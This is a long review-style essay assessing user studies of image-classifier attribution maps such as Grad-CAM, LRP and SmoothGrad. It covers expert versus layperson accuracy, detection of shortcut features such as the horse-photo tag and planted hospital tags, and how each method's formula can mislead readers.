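The paper doesn't give the standard deviation of participants' overall accuracy, but chance alone would make it about 0.10 over 24 questions. If it was 0.10, the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 9 percentage points. The best and worst maps in the table are 7 points apart, so the survey would probably have missed an advantage for experienced people as large as Grad-CAM's over Integrated Gradients.

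Combining everyone with any experience into one group of 71 lowers the smallest detectable difference to about 0.48 standard deviations, or 5 points. But nearly half of that group had worked with machine learning for less than a year.

Of the 71 participants who rated their experience, 43 called it somewhat helpful for the survey and 11 called it very helpful. They may have been wrong, or the benefit may have been too small for the survey to show.

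The task also gave participants little chance to use their experience. Because it hid the model's prediction, they couldn't ask whether the highlighted region was likely to lead a network to that label, which is the question an engineer reading maps at work would normally ask first.

### Experts and laypeople on the same task

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 laypeople and 11 experts the labels that ResNet-34, an ImageNet classifier, gave to photographs, and asked whether the labels were correct. Of the laypeople, 161 judged ordinary ImageNet photographs and 159 judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. Before each question, participants read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three typical pictures of it.

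Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence score, and most also saw one visual aid. Some saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the set of pixels that best supports the predicted class. Others saw a map of the most eye-catching object in the photograph, made by separate software and unrelated to the classifier's decision. The rest saw the three training images of the predicted class that most resembled the photograph, as measured inside the network. Each condition had 30 to 35 laypeople, who each answered 30 scored questions.

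| Visual aid | Laypeople, ImageNet | Laypeople, Stanford Dogs | Experts, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 68.0% (5 people) |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | not tested |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% | not tested |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% | 76.7% (6 people) |

These figures overstate how well participants did. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the images in the lay experiment, and half of those were photographs the researchers had subtly altered to fool it. Someone who answered "no" every time would have scored about 67%, higher than the average score on dog images in any condition.

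The attribution maps made almost no difference to laypeople's accuracy on ImageNet. On dogs, Extremal Perturbation significantly reduced their accuracy compared with the confidence score alone. According to the paper's appendix, the loss came from accepting wrong breed labels. On unaltered photographs, laypeople without a visual aid rejected 42% of the wrong labels, but those with Extremal Perturbation maps rejected only 32%. The maps often highlighted a dog's whole face, which looks like reasonable evidence for almost any breed.

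In Nguyen and colleagues' study, laypeople said before each question whether they already knew the dog breed. With Grad-CAM, their accuracy was 60.8% for breeds they knew and 60.3% for breeds they didn't. This gives only limited support to the paper's suggestion that laypeople did badly on dogs because they know little about breeds. Knowing a breed by name may not be enough to tell it from a close relative, and the definition and sample pictures may have helped participants who had never heard of it.

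The maps do better if the results are weighted by how often easy and hard images occur in ImageNet. Laypeople would then be right 84.8% of the time without a visual aid and 88.8% with Grad-CAM. Most of this gain comes from accepting more of the classifier's easy, correct predictions, which are by far the most common. The appendix's figures imply an accuracy of about 87% with the map of the eye-catching object, so people get part of the benefit even from a map that doesn't show the model's own evidence.

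The 11 experts were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision who knew both ImageNet and the type of explanation they were using. Even so, those shown Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for laypeople. When shown similar training images, experts and laypeople scored almost the same.

Five people are too few to show that experts do worse than laypeople, or even that they do no better. Their scores varied so much that a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 points in favour of laypeople to 6 points in favour of experts. The researchers also recruited one expert group from people familiar with attribution maps and the other from people familiar with nearest-neighbour methods, so the gap between the two groups may partly reflect differences between their members.

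This experiment did not measure how much the maps helped AI experts, because no experts worked without a visual aid. Müller nevertheless cites it as evidence that experts benefited no more from maps than laypeople did.

### Experience and the search for faults

Engineers are more likely to use attribution maps to find out what is wrong with a model than to check one label at a time. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, observed 18 machine-learning practitioners as they decided whether a classifier for ten bird species was ready for release.

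The researchers had built faults into the model. For example, a cactus appeared in every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker and in no photograph of any other species. In one-hour sessions, participants could consult attribution maps, written lists of the features the model relied on, tables of its errors, and notes on how bird experts identify each species.

Six participants had built at most one computer-vision model, five had less than four years' experience, and seven had more. Most of the highly experienced participants relied mainly on the maps, because they already knew how to use them. Less experienced participants switched more freely between the maps and the written lists. Müller concludes from this study that AI experts rely on maps more than others do, but Balayn and colleagues found no strong correlation between expertise and the type of explanation people used.

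People can rely on maps without reading them accurately. Participants found an average of 3.5 faults and a suitable correction for each, and those with more experience generally found more. Some people without computer vision experience found at most one fault and did not know where to start.

However, three of the seven highly experienced participants found fewer than two faults, and the researchers left them out of the plotted comparison. They explain that these participants had a different idea of how to look for faults and did not want to examine the features the model used. Even if that is true, a comparison meant to show whether experience helps should include them, and leaving them out makes experience look more useful than it was.

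Even the participants' successes are hard to credit to the maps, because everyone had the same tools and no group worked without maps. Experienced people may have found more faults simply because they knew how to organise the search.

Practitioners also misread the maps. Some assumed that the map must be highlighting a proper reason for the label when the model classified an image correctly, and the cause of the error when it did not. Someone who reasons like this would accept an angler's fingers as good evidence for the label "tench" as long as the label was right. Most participants did not think to look for faults behind correct predictions until the researchers prompted them. One decided after a few images that the model relied too much on colour, found more images that seemed to confirm it, and stopped looking for anything else.

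More recent comparisons of experts and novices have moved away from images. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment by Zöller and colleagues, with 36 participants, on a system that builds machine-learning models automatically. Only the machine-learning experts came to understand the learning process better. This suggests that some explanations help only people with the right background, but understanding how a system builds models is a different task from interpreting a heatmap.

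In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), ten novices and ten experts used three explanation methods, including KernelSHAP, in a tool that requires no programming. The study measured usability and satisfaction, so it would not show which group interpreted the explanations more accurately. For attribution maps, Nguyen and colleagues' test of 11 experts is still the most direct comparison with laypeople, despite its weaknesses.

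### Learning how one model behaves

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can learn to predict a classifier's labels from a few examples. They recruited 1,150 people online for three experiments and analysed about 240 in each after removing those who did not cooperate. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images labelled by the model, then predicted its labels for seven new images. They could look back at the examples during the test but never saw maps of the test images.

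This design prevents an explanation from revealing the answer. If a method always highlighted the top of the image for one class and the bottom for the other, people who saw maps during the test could score perfectly without understanding anything about the model.

Each experiment divided participants into eight groups of about 30. One group saw the examples without maps. Another saw control maps, which highlighted what stands out in the picture and were computed without the model. This group tested whether any kind of highlighting would make people more attentive. The other six groups each saw maps from a different explanation method.

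The experiments used three pairs of classes. In the first, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that people could not separate by shape. In the third, ResNet-50 labelled kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confuses. For the huskies and foxes, the researchers chose images so that the model was wrong half the time. Someone who just named the animal, as belief projection would suggest, would therefore match the model's label about half the time.

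The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, for five of the eight groups. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over the group without maps.

| Maps shown with the examples | Husky or wolf | Leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
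| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. It was the only method in the experiment that helped significantly with both the huskies and the leaves. Grad-CAM had the largest effect on the huskies, raising accuracy by 21 points. No method helped with the foxes.

All eight groups became equally familiar with the model, so the averages show the effect of the maps. Comparing the rounds gives a rough idea of the effect of familiarity. Without maps, accuracy rose from 56% in the first round to 63% in the last for huskies and wolves, and from 70% to 79% for leaves. For foxes it was 59% in both. Ten more examples seem to have helped with two of the three models, although practice at the task may explain some of the improvement. Participants were not tested before they saw any examples, so the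 effect of the first five is unknown.

The maps did not become more useful over the rounds as people got to know the model. Grad-CAM's advantage for huskies was 22 points in the first round and 21 in the last, while SmoothGrad's advantage for leaves fell from 13 points to 8. People who saw the snow highlighted apparently needed only a few maps to work out what the model was doing. But participants saw only fifteen examples, and an engineer who has worked with a model for months may use its maps differently.

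Colin and colleagues attribute the failure with foxes to a limit of attribution maps, which show where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. A map may highlight the ears of both foxes without showing whether the model responds to their shape, their size or the texture of the fur. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more similar. This pattern rests on only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways. Maps that scored well on a standard measure of faithfulness were no more useful to people, so low faithfulness did not seem to explain the failure.

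Alqaraawi and colleagues gave people more examples for each decision and found a smaller benefit. For each of 14 photographs, their 64 participants predicted whether a network trained to detect 20 kinds of object would detect a given object, either a cat or a horse. They could study 12 similar training images for each photograph. The network had correctly detected the object in six of these, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it was absent. Half of the participants saw LRP maps beside these examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction about.

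Participants who saw maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). Their confidence did not change. Across both groups, people predicted the answer correctly for 79% of the images that the network had classified correctly, but for only 47% of its false detections and 37% of its misses. They expected the network to be correct on 67% of the photographs, but it was correct on only 43%.

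Surprisingly, people still overestimated the network by a lot after seeing it get half of the examples wrong. Belief projection could explain this, since a person who clearly sees a horse will find it hard to imagine a network missing it. If so, a few examples of failure are not enough to overcome the tendency. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the differences between types of image, because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks.

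The maps did influence what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of those named by the group with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, compared with 55% for the group without maps. The group without maps more often mentioned general properties of the image, such as the background and lighting. The maps might therefore have made it harder to notice, for example, that the network had missed a cat because the photograph was too dark.

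All of these participants had technical backgrounds, but the researchers did not control for experience with machine learning. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited people with such experience and also gave them examples of the models' behaviour. In one task, participants studied 32 images with the predictions of two models meant to detect trains and buses, then judged which model was more likely to be right about each new image. The researchers had trained one model on the wrong images, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead.

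Without maps, participants answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. They answered 80.0% correctly when SmoothGrad maps accompanied only the examples, and 48.9% when the maps accompanied both the examples and the test images. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even an artificial map designed to nearly reveal the answer produced no significant improvement. Judging from the confidence intervals, each group had only five to seven people, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

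Participants' written answers are more revealing. In the group without maps, 17% mentioned that one of the models responded to cars, compared with 42% of those who had seen the artificial maps. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. One simple pattern was that blurring never changed the answer if the model had originally answered that there was no train or bus. Among people without maps, 83% described this pattern, but only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. Some of those with maps instead described elaborate theories about viewing angles and streaks of colour. These groups were also very small, but the results suggest that a map can distract even people who know machine learning from a pattern they would otherwise notice.

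Newer experiments still give all participants the same amount of practice with the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learn to predict a simulated AI's answers from heatmaps on time-series graphs. They see the AI's answer after each of 20 practice questions, then answer 20 more without it. Depending on the group, the heatmaps overlap the truly important region by 55%, 70%, 85% or 100%. This design isolates the effect of a heatmap's accuracy well, but testing the effect of familiarity with the model would also require varying the number of practice questions.

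### Does the task explain the mixed results?

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared showing people maps with showing them none. Of these 47, 55% reported a benefit, 30% reported harm and 70% reported no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because studies often found different effects in different conditions.

Müller attributes the differences to the task. An attribution map shows where the model found its evidence, so it should help when the reader needs to know that and do little otherwise. The table applies this idea to the experiments above that tested readers with and without maps.

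| Experiment | What the reader has to work out | Does location answer it? | Effect of maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | Whether the model uses the animal or the background | Yes | Up to 21 points better |
| Leaf families | Which part of the leaf the model uses | Largely | Up to 10 points better |
| Kit fox or red fox | Which property of similar-looking features matters | No | No improvement |
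| Correctness of ImageNet labels | Whether the label fits the object | Rarely | Less than 2 points better |
| Cat or horse detection | Whether the model will find what it needs in a new image | Partly | 6 points better |
| Train and bus detectors | Which model responds to cars | Yes | No reliable improvement |

The explanation fits most of these results, but it is easier to decide what a task requires once the result is known. Müller also based the explanation on studies that include the first five experiments in the table, so those experiments can't test it independently. The three experiments by Colin and colleagues come closest to an independent test. They gave participants the same instructions and were meant to differ only in the information participants needed, but the images and networks also differed.

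In some studies, maps did not reliably help people even when location should have been useful. Im and colleagues chose a fault that a map should be able to reveal and found no reliable improvement, though their groups were very small. Müller also reports inconsistent results from tasks in which people had to understand which image features affected an AI's performance. Knowing which parts of an image influenced the model may be necessary but not sufficient for some tasks.

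If Müller is right, researchers have looked for an expert advantage in the wrong tasks. When a map highlights the whole dog whether the breed label is right or wrong, people who know machine learning can't learn much more from it than other readers can. Experience should matter more in the search for faults, where the reader has to form a hypothesis about the training data from a highlighted cactus and then test it. Balayn and colleagues studied that task, but they had no comparison group that worked without maps.

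The review can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of expertise, because so few studies examined expertise. At least 42 of the 68 studies tested laypeople, and another 11 did not report who took part. Only two studies, by Nguyen and colleagues and by Balayn and colleagues, examined the effect of AI expertise. One other, on radiologists, examined expertise in the subject of the images.

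The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) instead attributes the conflicting results partly to differences in what participants know from one study to another. It has little evidence for this, because most of the studies it covers do not describe their participants' expertise in enough detail to compare them.

Both explanations could be true. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for experience with machine learning, and their participants were members of the public. Someone who knows that image classifiers often rely on texture might think of the fur when a patch of fox is highlighted, while someone without that knowledge might think of the shape of the ear. The map could then give the first reader a useful clue about which feature the model used, as well as which part of the image.

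## Does knowing the training data help people catch a model that relies on the wrong features?

Readers with machine learning experience may suspect a shortcut, but they need to know the dataset to tell which accidental correlations the training images contain. Test accuracy rarely exposes such a shortcut, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same correlations.

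In the standard example, an attribution map exposed a horse classifier's reliance on a photographer's tag. A later experiment tested more directly how much it helps to know about such signals, by telling only some participants about them.

### The horse classifier

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark set of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small local patterns across an image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. Both detected horses well. The network's average precision, a standard score, was 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier's was 80.5%, according to the appendix to the preprint version.

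For the same photograph, the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was strongest in the lower left corner, over a small tag naming the photograph's source. The researchers then checked the dataset and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse images. People had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

Readers needed almost no subject knowledge to see that something was odd. But they couldn't tell from the map whether the classifier was using the tag or the map was wrong, the same doubt that arises with the angler's fingers in the tench photographs. Knowing that the tags appeared mainly on horse images made a shortcut much more likely. The researchers didn't know this beforehand and learned it only because the map made them suspicious and they could search the images.

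They then tested the suspicion by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer labelled it a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the map because they show directly that the tag changes the prediction.

The same team also overlooked a shortcut. Their neural network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that the researchers had added at the edges of the images to make them square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. The researchers had inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing the shortcut, and found it only when an algorithm grouped maps with similar patterns. They knew the padding was there, but evidently did not consider that a network might use it.

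Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, question how much a highlighted watermark reveals. They trained networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog pictures. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermark. The networks trained on the uneven version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

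Yet the maps barely differed between these networks and the others. With all five explanation methods, including LRP and Integrated Gradients, the watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance, whichever version of the data the network was trained on. In a comparison of networks trained on the uneven and even versions, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in networks trained on images without watermarks.

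The horse case still stands because it rests on the edited photographs. Clark and colleagues tested only neural networks, and the neural network in the horse study did not use the tag in its predictions, nor did its maps highlight it. They also discarded the sign of each pixel's contribution, so evidence for and against a class counted equally. Still, their result makes dataset knowledge more important. Someone who sees a highlighted watermark needs to know whether it was more common in one class, and even then should edit the image to check that the model uses it.

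### Building models with a known fault

Reports of people catching shortcuts cannot show how often people miss them, because a missed shortcut usually stays unknown. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, solved this problem by planting the shortcuts themselves. They had in mind an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

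Their models performed three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, and recognising ten dog breeds. For each defective model, the researchers added a signal to the training images of a single class. It was one of the following:

- a tag with the letters "MGH", from a hospital
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blur applied to the background.

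In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on those of children who had not reached puberty, so a network could learn to answer "pre-puberty" whenever it detected the tag.

To check that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers calculated a spurious score. They took images without the signal that the model had not assigned to the affected class, added the signal, and counted how often the model switched to that class:

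spurious score = P(f(x with the signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

Here x is the original image, f gives the predicted class, and j is the class that carried the signal in training. If the model switches to "pre-puberty" on 90 out of 100 such X-rays when the tag is added, its score is 0.9. The researchers called a model defective if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

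### What the maps showed

The researchers computed maps with four methods: Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Gradient maps show how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive values as that sensitivity passes back through the network.

They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They used it for three measures:

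- **Known-signal detection** compares the defective model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the defective and sound models' maps of an untagged image. A high score is bad, because nothing in the defective model's map would alert the reader.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' maps of a tagged image. A high score is bad, because the sound model looks as though it had the same fault.

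A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the sound model's map of a tagged image with the ideal map for the defective model. The table gives the results for the tag in two of the tasks.

| Task and method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | Sound model's map vs. ideal tag map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
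| Hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The detection scores suggest that a reader who knows about the tag will see it highlighted when looking at a tagged image, but the last column shows that the sound models' maps often highlighted it too. For dogs, the sound model's gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal tag map than the defective model's (0.76 against 0.71). So knowing which signal to look for isn't enough to tell whether the model uses it, which agrees with what Clark and colleagues later found for watermarks.

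The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods on hand X-rays, the scores were 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule, so the two models' maps of untagged images looked quite different. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps give no sign of an unknown tag. The difference may have nothing to do with the tag, because two sound models trained separately may also produce different maps. The similarity between two such models' maps would be a useful baseline. In practice, a reader usually has only one model and cannot make the comparison.

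The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. On hand X-rays, its known-signal detection scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.21. A blur has no outline that could show up in a map, and a highlighted background could have many causes.

### Why the signal has to be in the picture

An attribution map divides up the evidence in one particular image. If the image has no tag, the tag cannot be part of that evidence, however strongly the model would respond to one. For Integrated Gradients, this follows from the formula:

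attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average sensitivity to pixel i along the path from b to x

Here xᵢ is the pixel's value in the image and bᵢ is its value in the baseline, usually a black image. With a black baseline, xᵢ and bᵢ are equal in an empty black corner of an X-ray, so the attribution there is exactly zero. The map will be blank in that corner whether the model ignores the corner or depends completely on whether it contains a white tag.

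Other methods can reveal that a model relies on a tag even when the image has none. A gradient map measures what would happen if a pixel changed, so it can highlight an empty place where a tag would affect the answer. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a classifier that learned to recognise cars by a white square in the corner. On images without the square, the strongest point of the map still fell on the empty corner 92% of the time for Grad-CAM and 56% of the time for a simple gradient map. But a reader who did not know about the squares would see only a bright patch over nothing, and might reasonably take it for a fault in the map.

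People can also look for the signal in the training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not show the missing patch. The researchers instead found the training image that had most influenced the prediction and mapped the pixels responsible for that influence. This map revealed the patch.

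Adebayo and colleagues advise readers to choose an image containing the suspected signal and to compute the map for the class that the signal goes with. Readers can make these choices only if they already suspect a signal. However, the cause-for-concern measure tests only images that lack the signal, and a reader who doesn't know about a signal may still see images that contain it. If a fifth of horse photographs have a tag, someone who inspects ten at random without suspecting anything has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one. Similarity scores cannot show whether that person would then notice the problem.

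### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. The team told a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious signals. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

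Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps or one of two explanations that are not heatmaps, TCAV or influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures, such as floppy ears or a tag. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each affected the model's performance on a given test image. The table shows the median ratings.

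| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With SmoothGrad, the median rating for the defective model was 3 in both groups, so knowing about spurious signals made no visible difference. Only informed participants using TCAV gave it a median rating below the middle of the scale. TCAV may have made the warning easier to use because it gives a named concept its own score. With a heatmap, the reader has to find the signal in the image and decide whether the highlighting is strong enough to matter.

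A good reader should also rate the sound model higher than the defective one, and on this measure the results look different. With SmoothGrad, the median ratings were one point apart whether or not people had received the warning. Uninformed participants who saw no explanation gave both models a 4, so the maps may have helped people a little even without a warning. The paper marks the uninformed SmoothGrad group's lower rating of the defective model as statistically significant, apparently in comparison with people who saw no explanation. But that rating was a 3, which is neutral and would not necessarily keep a defective model out of use.

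For TCAV, the warning lowered the median rating by one point for both models, from 4 to 3 for the sound one and from 3 to 2 for the defective one. This is what general caution would produce. Someone who takes a point off every rating will reject more bad models but also more good ones, and will be no better at telling them apart.

The warning also seemed to make the group without explanations more cautious, lowering its median rating for the sound model from 4 to 3. But its median for the defective model stayed at 4, so warned participants rated the defective model higher than the sound one. General caution cannot explain this, and neither can better reading of the maps, since this group saw only the predictions. The result may be due to random variation. In the SmoothGrad group, the warning did not change either median.

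Medians are a weak basis for choosing between these explanations. If ten people all rate a model 3 and four of them then change their rating to 1, the median is still 3, although four people have firmly rejected the model. The warning could have had such an effect on readers of the SmoothGrad maps without appearing in the table. A median can also jump by a whole point when only one or two people near the middle change their ratings. The paper marks some medians of 4 as significant although the group without explanations also had a median of 4, presumably because its tests compared means.

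Those tests compared types of explanation with each other. Finding out whether the warning improved people's reading would require testing, on the individual ratings, whether the warning widened the gap between the sound and defective models. It would also help to count how many participants named the planted signal as their reason, since someone can give a defective model a low rating for an irrelevant reason.

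It is also not entirely clear what the informed participants knew. The paper says both that they were told of "potential spurious signals" and that they had prior knowledge of the signal. A general warning that models can rely on spurious signals is much less useful than being told that one breed's training photographs all had a hospital tag. Neither would make a participant as familiar with the data as looking through thousands of the training images.

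### Can a map reveal a signal that nobody suspects?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion that explanations are ineffective when the signal is unknown, and criticise the similarity measures. On simple drawings of shapes, they compared an artificial explanation method that always highlighted the right place with one that produced random noise. The perfect method scored 1.00 for known-signal detection, and the noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity of almost zero between two random images, so the similarity index seems to depend heavily on how the maps are prepared.

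Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test, which replaces the reader with a second machine-learning classifier. For each of three planted signals (a square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 defective and 100 sound models. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could identify other models as defective or sound from single explanations. The Explainer Divergence Score is the share it got right, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

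With Integrated Gradients maps, the scores were between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on pictures of three-dimensional shapes. For the three-dimensional shapes, accuracy was at least 98% even on pictures that did not contain the signal and belonged to an unaffected class. A shortcut can evidently change how a network processes images unrelated to it, and those changes appear in the maps. A map of a clean image can therefore contain information about the signal, even though the signal isn't there to highlight.

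Cardozo and colleagues did not test people, and they acknowledge that human readers often cannot see the information their classifier used. The classifier also learned from many labelled maps of models with exactly the same planted signal, an advantage that an engineer with one model lacks. The signal was therefore unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it. The results do suggest a use for software that compares many maps, such as the algorithm that found the aeroplane padding.

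### Other experiments with people

People can sometimes discover a shortcut from maps without being warned about it. The described procedure for Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf experiment included no warning, yet Grad-CAM maps clearly helped people predict the biased classifier's answers.

Several features of that task made the shortcut easier to find. The background was visible in every picture, and half of the examples were mistakes, so participants could see that the classifier was not just recognising the animal. They also had to predict the model's answers, which gave them a reason to look for a rule. Adebayo and colleagues instead asked participants for a recommendation, which they could give without working out what the model does. When Balayn and colleagues watched AI experts look for bugs, the experts tended to ignore correct predictions until prompted.

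*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested two other types of explanation for the same purpose. It used pictures of artificial animals made of blocks, so that the researchers could control which features the model relied on. Participants tried to identify these features, such as the animal's colour. Neither automatically discovered concepts nor altered versions of the images helped them significantly more than a simple display based only on the model's outputs.

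No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between informed and uninformed readers of heatmaps. In the closest recent experiment, from *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants try to improve two models by marking concepts the models should not use. One model presents its concepts as groups of image patches and the other as words, some of which the researchers added as likely distractions. The instructions warn every participant about shortcuts, with the example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow, so the experiment cannot measure how much the warning helps.

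## Does understanding the explanation method prevent misreadings?

Someone who has heard about the anglers' fingers or the hospital tag knows where to look on an attribution map. To draw a conclusion from what they find there, they also need to know what the colours measure, which depends on the explanation method. A method's formula shows which mistakes a reader could make, but few experiments have measured how often people make them or whether teaching people the formula would help.

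### What the colours measure

Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, which holds a stack of small grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a scaly texture, responds at each position in the picture. The method calculates how much each grid matters to the score of the chosen class and adds the grids up with those weights:

αₖ = average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all positions

map = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ)

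Here y is the class score and Aₖ is the k-th grid. The derivative ∂y/∂Aₖ measures how much the score would rise if the response at a position rose slightly. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

Suppose one pattern has a weight of 0.5 and another −0.8. Where their responses are 2 and 1, the map's value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. Where the responses are 1 and 2, the sum is −1.1, which ReLU turns into 0. Where neither pattern responds, the value is also 0. A reader who doesn't know about the ReLU step will think that both blank areas were irrelevant, although one of them contained strong evidence against the class.

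Grad-CAM's smooth outlines can also mislead, because software blends the cells of the coarse grid together when it enlarges the map. The edge of a red patch may seem to trace the angler's hand closely when its shape comes mostly from the enlargement. Most software also rescales each map so that its highest value gets the strongest colour. Two photographs can therefore show equally red patches even though the evidence was much weaker in one.

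When the basic form of LRP passes the class score back through the network, each unit j divides its share, Rⱼ, among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j. If a unit has a share of 3 and its three inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1, the inputs receive 2, 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 3.

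LRP maps usually show the negative shares in blue. Many Grad-CAM maps use blue for their lowest values, so someone used to those maps may dismiss the blue areas of an LRP map as unimportant when they counted against the class. A map without blue can also mislead, because Bach and colleagues proposed more than one rule for dividing the score, and some versions of LRP drop the negative contributions at every step. A reader has to know which version produced the map before concluding that the image contained no evidence against the class.

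LIME describes the network's behaviour around one image with a linear formula:

g(z) = w₀ + Σ wₛzₛ

For each patch s, zₛ is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if LIME has greyed it out. LIME chooses the weights wₛ, which the map shows, so that g matches the network's output as closely as possible over many partly greyed versions of the image. It gives more importance to versions that resemble the original.

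A linear formula cannot represent interactions between patches. For example, two networks might score a photograph with only two patches, a hand and a fish, for the class "tench". The first gives a score of 1 if both patches are visible and 0 otherwise. The second gives a score of 1 if at least one patch is visible and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations of visible and hidden patches count equally, the best-fitting weights for both networks are 0.5 for each patch. The fits differ only in the constant w₀, which the map does not show.

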